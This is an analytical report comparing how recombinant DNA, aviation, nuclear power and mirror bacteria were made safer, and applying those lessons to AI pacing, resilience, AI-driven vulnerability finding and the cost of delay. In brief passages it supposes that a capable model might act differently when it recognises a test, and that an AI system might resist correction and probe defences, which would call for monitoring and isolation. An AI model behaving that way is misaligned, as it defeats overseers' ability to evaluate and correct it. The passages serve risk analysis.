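Statistical studies can estimate what a safety rule cost, but they often leave out what it achieved. Case histories can cover both, though less precisely. In 1974, some of the inventors of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, asked for a pause in their own work. Airliners and nuclear power stations have operated under strict licensing for decades, with very different results. Some of the scientists best placed to make mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, want nobody to try.

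| | Recombinant DNA | Airliners | Nuclear power in the US | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Two types of experiment, then graded rules for most others | Every design, airline and pilot needs approval | Every plant needs approval, and rules often changed during construction | One goal, the creation of a living mirror cell |
| Who decided | Scientists, then their main funder | Governments, partly under a treaty | A federal regulator | Scientists and some funders |
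| Duration | A pause of seven months, then strict rules until about 1980 | Permanent | Permanent | Since December 2024, with no end date |
| What continued | Other genetics research | Nearly all flights | Existing plants, but few new ones | Research on mirror-image molecules |
| Value protected | Health, and public trust in science | Passengers' lives | Safety from radiation | Health and ecosystems |
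| Main loss | Two or three years of research at most | Time and money spent on approval | Cheaper power and cleaner air | Little so far |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to warn him that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

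The following July, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. In their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but apparently all of them complied.

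In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules matched to risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of risk. Work at the lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including any with toxin genes, remained off limits. Berg and colleagues wrote that protection should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more.

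The scientists also worried about what would happen if they failed to agree. The night before the vote, lawyers described how courts could hold them liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their rules. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

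The NIH turned the statement into guidelines in 1976. Congress debated several bills but passed none, so the guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, though most companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines soon proved too strict, and the first version had no procedure for changing them. The NIH added one in December 1978. By July 1981 it had exempted most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies, as Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but the NIH kept them mandatory for institutions it funded.

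In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that all this set research back by two or three years at most. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that hundreds of millions of experiments have since taken place without any documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a pause can delay research only briefly, but poor evidence that a pause prevents disasters, because the danger was probably small all along. Fredrickson adds that the containment rules made it harder to find out how large the danger was.

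Critics also object to what the scientists at Asilomar left out. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, partly because they feared an alarmist reaction. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, which the meeting never formally discussed. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that Asilomar encouraged the belief that only experts should guide the rules, and that physical risk should be their main concern. Scientists were then unprepared when farmers and governments in poorer countries objected to genetically modified crops for other reasons, such as who would own the seeds.

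Berg replies that these problems were still far off, whereas people were already planning the experiments. That is a fair defence of a short meeting's agenda, but it doesn't explain why non-scientists had so little say afterwards. They did have a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT agreed to stop some of their research while an eight-member citizens' board studied the risks. The city then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. The scientists' fear that ordinary people would simply ban their research was wrong in Cambridge, though one city can't show how the public would have decided elsewhere.

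### Learning from crashes

Aviation shows more clearly that safety and growth can go together. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to figures from MIT's Arnold Barnett in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News). Meanwhile, traffic grew from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to roughly 4 billion a year by the end of the 2010s. Four billion boardings a year would result in about 11,400 deaths at the earlier level of risk, compared with about 290 at the later one.

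Last year was worse than average for air safety. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board, more than half of them in one crash in India. But fatal accidents have become rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25.

Before a new model of airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show a regulator that the design meets detailed standards. For example, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than once in a billion flying hours. Certification can miss a fatal flaw, as it did with the 737 MAX, especially if the regulator leaves too much of the checking to the manufacturer.

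Investigators then have to find the flaw. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and in 1954 two of them broke up over the Mediterranean. Britain grounded the model, and engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. During those four years, passengers could still fly in other aircraft.

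In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own crews and not its competitors, according to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The crash led to a national system through which pilots, mechanics and others can report mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system and gives people who report limited immunity from penalties, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish those who file them. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

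Nobody has measured how much each of these practices contributed. Barnett credits a mixture of technology, training and regulation, but his study measures only the trend, not its causes. In 2018–22 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the countries with the worst safety records than in those with the best. Airlines in both groups buy many of the same aircraft, which suggests that institutions matter, though poorer countries also tend to have older fleets and worse airports. Many governments also neglect accident investigations. IATA found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met treaty obligations, and only 19 percent did in Africa, which has the highest accident rate.

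### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

American nuclear power also had licences, inspectors and accident investigations, but it nearly stopped growing. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, utilities began no new reactors for more than three decades, although orders had already collapsed as growth in electricity demand slowed. Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

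Studies disagree about how much of the rising cost of building nuclear plants was due to safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants built to an existing design tended to cost more than the first plant of that design. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

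These categories don't settle the question, because a rule can also raise indirect expenses. If a new requirement arrives when a wall is half finished, the builder has to pay engineers to redesign it and supervisors to watch workers redo it. The Cato Institute says rework like this contributed to especially large overruns in the 1970s and 1980s. It also says that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of bad management, and that some rules followed real accidents, such as a 1975 cable fire at a plant in Alabama. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation is the main cause, but the institute campaigns for nuclear power.

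Comparisons between countries suggest that factors other than safety requirements strongly affect the cost and construction time of nuclear reactors. Reactors in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, against more than $8,000 in the West. McMahon reports in *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* that an MIT team blamed this mainly on project design and construction management. A French-designed reactor took about 9 years to build at Taishan, in China, and the same type took 17 at Flamanville, in France. In a thesis on reactor costs, Heikkilä found that labour and material prices largely explain why this design costs more in England than in China, but that two safety features added to a Korean design for the European market explain a significant part of its extra cost.

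If a nuclear plant opens late or never opens, utilities may have to burn coal or gas instead. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas causes 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but even if nuclear power had caused ten times as many deaths, its rate would still be well below that of gas.

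A typical large reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it opens ten years late, the delay leads to about 1,900 deaths if coal fills the gap, or about 220 if gas does. The coal estimate is based on older European plants, so it would be too high for a modern one with good filters. Safety rules are also part of the reason nuclear power has a low death rate. The reactor at Chernobyl, for example, had no full containment building. So although delays led to deaths, it doesn't follow that regulators should have been lax. A nuclear regulator has to prevent reactor accidents, but nobody holds it responsible when a neighbouring coal plant stays open.

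### Closing one line of research

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by recognising molecules of the usual shape, so they might not stop it.

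In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them stress that they normally defend scientists' freedom and are asking for one exception.

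The exception does not cover mirror-image molecules, some of which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that the molecules are not inherently a problem, but technology that helps them to reproduce could be. The two can be hard to separate. Cells make proteins using ribosomes, so a mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. BBC Science Focus points out that the danger comes from combining two fields, research on mirror molecules and the effort to build an ordinary cell from scratch.

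An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) disputed the warning, saying it gave too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs available. But support for the restriction has grown. In February 2025 a conference at Asilomar marked the anniversary of the 1975 meeting, this time with ethicists, artists and indigenous organisations present, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). An appeal signed there opposed creating mirror life, and a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris took the same position in June. Some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped, according to Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life*.

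The restriction is still mostly voluntary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing and called for a global forum to develop rules, according to ECOticias. It is too early to call the restriction a success, because the scientists who gave the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up something they could make.

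### What helped

In a study of Asilomar, Katja Grace lists the size of the field and the involvement of business among the factors that may have affected the outcome. Together, the four cases suggest a longer list of conditions that make it easier to improve safety without stopping a technology:

1. Few people have to agree.
2. Somebody can enforce the rules, for example by withholding grants or grounding aircraft.
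3. The restriction has a narrow target, and people can tell beforehand whether their work falls within it.
4. Failures are visible, and people survive them in large enough numbers to investigate.
5. New evidence can make the rules either stricter or looser.
6. The people under restriction have little to lose from safety, or something to gain.

No case met all six conditions. The biologists of 1974 had no accidents to learn from. Aviation involves hundreds of airlines and a great deal of money, but passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, so a crash can hurt the company responsible. Mirror bacteria are a fairly narrow target with little money at stake, but the first visible failure could be irreversible.

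American nuclear power had a strong regulator and visible accidents, so those conditions aren't sufficient. It did worse on the fifth condition, because utilities often learned about new requirements after they had started building. Nobody had the authority to weigh a reactor's risks against those of the coal plant it would replace, either.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

In 1974, a letter from eleven scientists was enough to get laboratories around the world to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier AI models, so a small group could also agree to restrict training. But these companies work in countries that distrust one another, and far more people could build on a model once its developer has published it.

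Enforcing AI safety rules is possible but harder than enforcing the NIH guidelines. A biologist who broke those guidelines risked losing the grants that paid for the laboratory. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government usually has to pass a law instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for fines, but a company can release some products elsewhere first.

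AI as a whole is a very broad target, but some of its applications are narrower. A hospital knows whether it is buying software to detect sepsis, and a police force knows whether it is using facial recognition. Dangerous abilities are harder to define in advance. The biologists could tell from the plan for an experiment whether it involved a toxin gene, whereas developers may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Plans for pacing AI therefore need a measurable proxy for danger, such as computing power, which will sometimes be wrong.

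Many AI failures are also harder to see than a plane crash. When a model misses a case of sepsis, as Epic's first sepsis model often did, the patient's death may look like the result of illness alone. Confidential reporting could help, because a nurse or engineer may notice a problem long before it appears in statistics. Aviation's experience suggests sending these reports to a body that can neither punish the person reporting nor profit from the product.

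Feedback is the condition that AI meets best in some ways and worst in others. Companies can record how people use a model and correct its faults quickly. But a new model can behave differently from the previous one, so earlier evidence may not apply to it. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same while scientists studied it, so evidence from 1977 was still useful in 1981. A capable model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, which a metal fuselage in a tank of water cannot do.

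AI probably does worst on the last condition. Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle later disputes over biology, partly because economic self-interest had become much stronger. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications, whereas AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals. Aviation shows that a commercial industry can still be safe if the people it might harm can take their business elsewhere. But many of the people AI could harm are not customers of the company responsible.

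These conditions favour treating different parts of AI differently. Medical software could follow aviation, with approval before use, investigation of failures and confidential reporting. The approach used for mirror bacteria might suit a few dangerous abilities, if developers can learn to recognise those abilities early enough. None of the four cases is a good model for developing ever more capable general-purpose systems.

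### The cases that are missing

Four hand-picked cases can't show how often technologies become safer without being stopped. Recombinant DNA and aviation are famous partly because they turned out well. A technology that people never manage to make safe may disappear, as passenger airships did after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and people looking for examples among technologies still in use can easily overlook it.

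Leaded petrol had an early pause much like the one before Asilomar. In 1924 several American workers died while making the lead additive. The company that sold it suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference and appointed a committee of experts. After about seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it recommended further study. Sales resumed, and the industry paid for most of the research that followed. Lead from car exhausts damaged children's brains for decades. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

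This pause was also short, voluntary and ended by experts. But the harm to the public was slow and spread thinly across millions of people, and the companies with most to lose from a ban controlled much of the evidence. The case supports the idea that visible failures and honest feedback matter, and suggests that a pause without them may do little except reassure people. A better test would examine every technology that prompted a serious early warning from experts, including technologies that disappeared or turned out to be harmless. It would count how many became safer and record what was given up to make them safer.

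Even aviation's success depended on being able to survive many failures. Well over 10,000 people died in airline accidents between 1968 and 1977, and investigators used lessons from those crashes to prevent later ones. If a single failure of some future AI system could kill as many people as all those crashes combined, its developers would have to learn mostly from near misses and tests.

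## Can protective technologies and institutions keep up with AI?

If a single failure could be too damaging to learn from, people need protection before it happens. One strategy is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the dangers they are meant to stop. This appeals to people who don't want to halt progress, because it mostly calls for more technology. The idea is old. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China developed and taught ways of defending cities, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

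### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because so many independent countries could develop it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but one breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, so Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

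*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three types that reduce it. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a danger that comes from elsewhere. Safety technologies, such as the containment building around a reactor, make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. Substitutes provide a similar benefit at lower risk, as wind power can when it replaces coal. In AI, an email scanner is defensive, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety technology, and the simpler models that Dobbe recommends for safety-critical jobs would be substitutes.

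To use this strategy, people have to predict what a technology will do while they can still change its timing, so the Collingridge dilemma applies. Bostrom's list shows how hard it can be to decide which technologies to speed up and which to delay. He wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Someone who fears AI most would want to delay it. He also listed surveillance as a technology worth promoting, because it helps governments enforce rules.

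### Defence without a ruler

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is especially worried about surveillance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and have never been able to watch everyone. He warns that AI might let a few hundred people, or even five, control a country. He therefore distrusts safety plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power.

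His alternative is defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", where the "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government. Good defences can also reduce the need for coercion. If buildings filter viruses out of the air, for example, a government has less reason to order people to stay at home.

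This adds to Bostrom's proposal, because two defences that save the same number of lives can have very different effects on a society's ability to revise its values. But people have to agree on what counts as an attack. Buterin points out that nearly everyone agrees who the attacker is when a thief breaks into an account, but people often disagree about which political claims are misleading. For such disputes he favours tools like Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post if users with different political views find the correction helpful.

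In 2025, Vitalik Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only "vague appeals" on how to deal with superintelligence, according to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*. He now proposes making people legally liable for harm from AI. In a passage quoted by Windows Central, he says he wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if liability isn't enough. So even a leading advocate of defence thinks a limit on AI development might be needed as a backup.

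### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Restrictions on AI models become harder to maintain as the models get cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite these figures and suggest ways for society to avoid harmful uses of widely available capabilities, defend against those that still occur, and remedy the damage.

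Suppose criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records until it pays. Police can help avoid such an attack by making prosecution more likely, and the hospital can help by taking staff contact details off its website. The hospital can defend itself by repairing its software and limiting who can open sensitive records. It can prepare to remedy the harm by keeping separate backups and practising how to work on paper. None of these measures changes the AI model, and most would also help against criminals who don't use AI.

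Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm. Bernardi and colleagues use the word a little differently, to mean the capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They warn that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and some harm from AI might become permanent much sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

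### Who benefits from slow adoption?

Society will have more time to build resilience if AI changes it slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and other organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also consider electricity normal, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they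 develop it, which gives society many opportunities to intervene.

Slow adoption is much less reassuring about misuse. A hospital may need a year to buy and install an AI security tool, but a criminal can start using one immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they say the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They still prefer resilience to restrictions on models. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay misuse only briefly.

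In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that too few people take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the human obstacles that slow its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster, whereas some people conclude that little will change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one of many defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

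The main objection to this view is that AI might soon overcome the obstacles. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that within two to ten years AI would begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked results than at open-ended ones, and that in one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. This is good evidence about the agents they tested, but it could soon be out of date. The strategy could fail even if the forecasters are partly wrong, because defenders could run out of time if AI improved even somewhat faster than hospitals and power companies could respond.

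### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is probably the best current test of the strategy, because some defenders got a powerful tool early. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of software flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software.

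In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws between January and early November. It could trace only 442 of them, about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. But it also says AI is an effective tool for finding flaws, and that this is true of far more than one company's model.

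Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes the results on a dashboard, which listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities on 2 November, 6,009 of them confirmed valid (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
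|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed in the public ledger | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

Of the 5,087 disclosed flaws, 217, or about 4 percent, were marked as fixed. By the end of November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629, or about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck wrote that having only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings looked like a staggering failure, but that comparison is unfair because experts had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

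Some of that rise may come from late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in batches. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products. So the programme has led to more repairs than the ledger lists, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has disclosed still have no confirmed fix.

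AI has made the first stage much faster than the others. Anthropic says its main limit is now the number of people who can check findings. In October it launched a free scanning service for projects that sign up. VulnCheck says this service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of the 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming 6 as minor flaws. One project can't show how accurate the service is overall, but every false report takes time that maintainers could have spent on repairs.

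Suppose a small project receives 10 valid reports of security flaws a month and can fix 6. After a year it has a backlog of 48. If AI doubles the number of reports and the maintainers work no faster, the backlog is 168. These flaws existed already, and attackers with similar tools may find them too. Anthropic plans to shorten its normal wait before publishing a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). One reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A shorter deadline may persuade a large company to act sooner, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to fix flaws.

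A software fix doesn't protect an organisation until it is installed. A hospital may first have to check that an update won't disrupt its scanners, or replace a machine whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates. If attackers get a comparable AI model six months after defenders do, and the hospital needs nine months to replace the machine, the hospital is exposed for three months even if defenders found the flaw on their first day with the model.

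It is hard to tell how many attacks this work has prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because organisations installed the fixes in time, or because attackers already had easier ways in.

AI can also reduce the amount of repair work. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model on 25 open-source projects to reduce their attack surface, the parts of a program that an attacker can reach. Removing a feature that nobody needs also removes its undiscovered flaws. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls this "the one thing that reliably works". Someone still has to decide which features nobody needs, and users may disagree.

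### Can attackers use the same tools?

AI models that help maintainers find software flaws can also help attackers find them. Kapoor and Narayanan respond by pointing to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for their development and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping websites. Their argument is convincing for a large software company, but less so for a school with no security staff.

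*Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether a technology could work only for defence. A company might come close by letting its AI model scan a program only with the maintainers' consent. That works while the company controls the model, but not once attackers can download one nearly as good.

Defences can also be too slow. If 100 people have a new disease and cases double every week, there will be 1,600 cases after four weeks and about 820,000 after thirteen. Buterin hopes that people around the world could have a vaccine or another preventive treatment within a month of an outbreak. Even a treatment that fast would need to be combined with measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air. Kapoor and Narayanan add that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. These measures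 don't depend on AI models refusing harmful requests, but a laboratory that skips the screening could undermine them.

Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving to recover. Bostrom says trial and error is futile against disasters that could end civilisation. A society can still try to avoid or defend against such a disaster, but it can't test its defences in a real one. An AI system that resisted correction might also find weaknesses in the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such a system much less likely than the AI Futures Project does, which explains much of their disagreement about policy.

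### The cost of relying on AI for defence

The people who could build resilience often have little incentive to do so. A volunteer who repairs a widely used program may protect millions of people and earn nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to organise and pay for better security in thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies. They want governments to fund security testing for these organisations and rewards for people who report flaws. Without this funding, early access to powerful models will mostly protect organisations that were already well defended.

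AI-based defences can also create a new dependence. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American power, transport and communications companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. If only AI can repair software fast enough to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, organisations may hand over the whole job and lose the staff who understood it. That would protect the power supply but contribute to gradual disempowerment.

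### Where protection is enough

Whether protective technologies and institutions can keep up with AI depends on the risk, especially how quickly it spreads and whether people can recover from it. This is a judgement, because nobody has tested most of the defences on a large scale.

| Risk | Useful protection | Is it enough without limits on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and ordinary fraud | Email scanners, safer logins and refunds | Probably, because most victims can recover and defenders can learn from each attack |
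| Attacks on well-maintained software | Finding, fixing and removing flaws | Probably, although some attacks will succeed |
| Attacks on hospitals, water and power | Installing repairs, keeping backups and practising manual operation | It could be, but most of the work still needs doing, so restricting models buys time |
| Engineered pandemics | Screening DNA orders, cleaner air and faster vaccines | Not yet, because a disease can spread faster than the response |
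| Gradual disempowerment | Limits on automating important decisions, and practice at working without AI | Only if people act before they lose the power to reverse course |
| An AI system that resists correction | Monitoring, isolation and secure computers | No, but it may buy time for work on alignment |

Time helps only if people use it to put defences in place. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first and widens access gradually. The company could begin each stage when certain repairs are done instead of on a set date. For example, it could restrict a model that is good at hacking until hospitals and utilities had installed fixes for most of the serious flaws the model had found. A company that waited would need some assurance that its competitors wouldn't release a similar model first.

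## How much delay is greater safety worth?

Slowing AI down delays its benefits even when it makes AI safer. A hospital that waits for security fixes, for example, may also be waiting for a model that would help its patients. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out when the added safety is worth the delay. Their answers range from not waiting at all to waiting millions of years, mostly because they consider different people's interests and expect different benefits from AI.

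### A break-even rule

Suppose a delay lowers the probability of a permanent catastrophe by Δp. Let V be the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and B the benefits that people forgo by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

Δp × V > B

In other words, the fall in risk has to be larger than B/V.

The first example assumes that only people alive today count, that a catastrophe would kill them all, and that AI would otherwise prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 170,000 people die each day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year out of roughly 8.2 billion, so B/V for one year's delay is about 0.75 percent. If a year's delay reduced the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, it would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost during the wait. If it reduced the risk only to 9.5 percent, it would save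 41 million on average and not be worthwhile.

No technology will prevent every death immediately, since new treatments need trials and factories. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, reducing the risk by 0.075 percentage points would justify the same delay. But counting only deaths leaves out the illness and poverty that AI might have relieved during the delay.

### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that if humans could settle nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that utilitarians who count every possible life should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasted a billion years and was equally good throughout, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Reducing the risk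 of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years.

The argument that a large future population justifies long delays for safety requires several assumptions. Future lives have to be good on the whole, creating a happy person has to be valuable in itself, and a delay has to postpone the future without making it worse. Benefits in the distant future also have to count as much as benefits now. If people instead discount value by 1 percent for each year they have to wait, a one-year delay reduces the total value by about 1 percent, however many people the future contains.

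| Who counts | Assumption about the benefits | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | AI would prevent all deaths | About 0.75 percentage points |
| A healthy 20-year-old | AI would prevent all deaths | About 0.07 points |
| A 70-year-old in a rich country | AI would prevent all deaths | About 2 points |
| All future people | A billion good years, with no discounting | A ten-millionth of a point |
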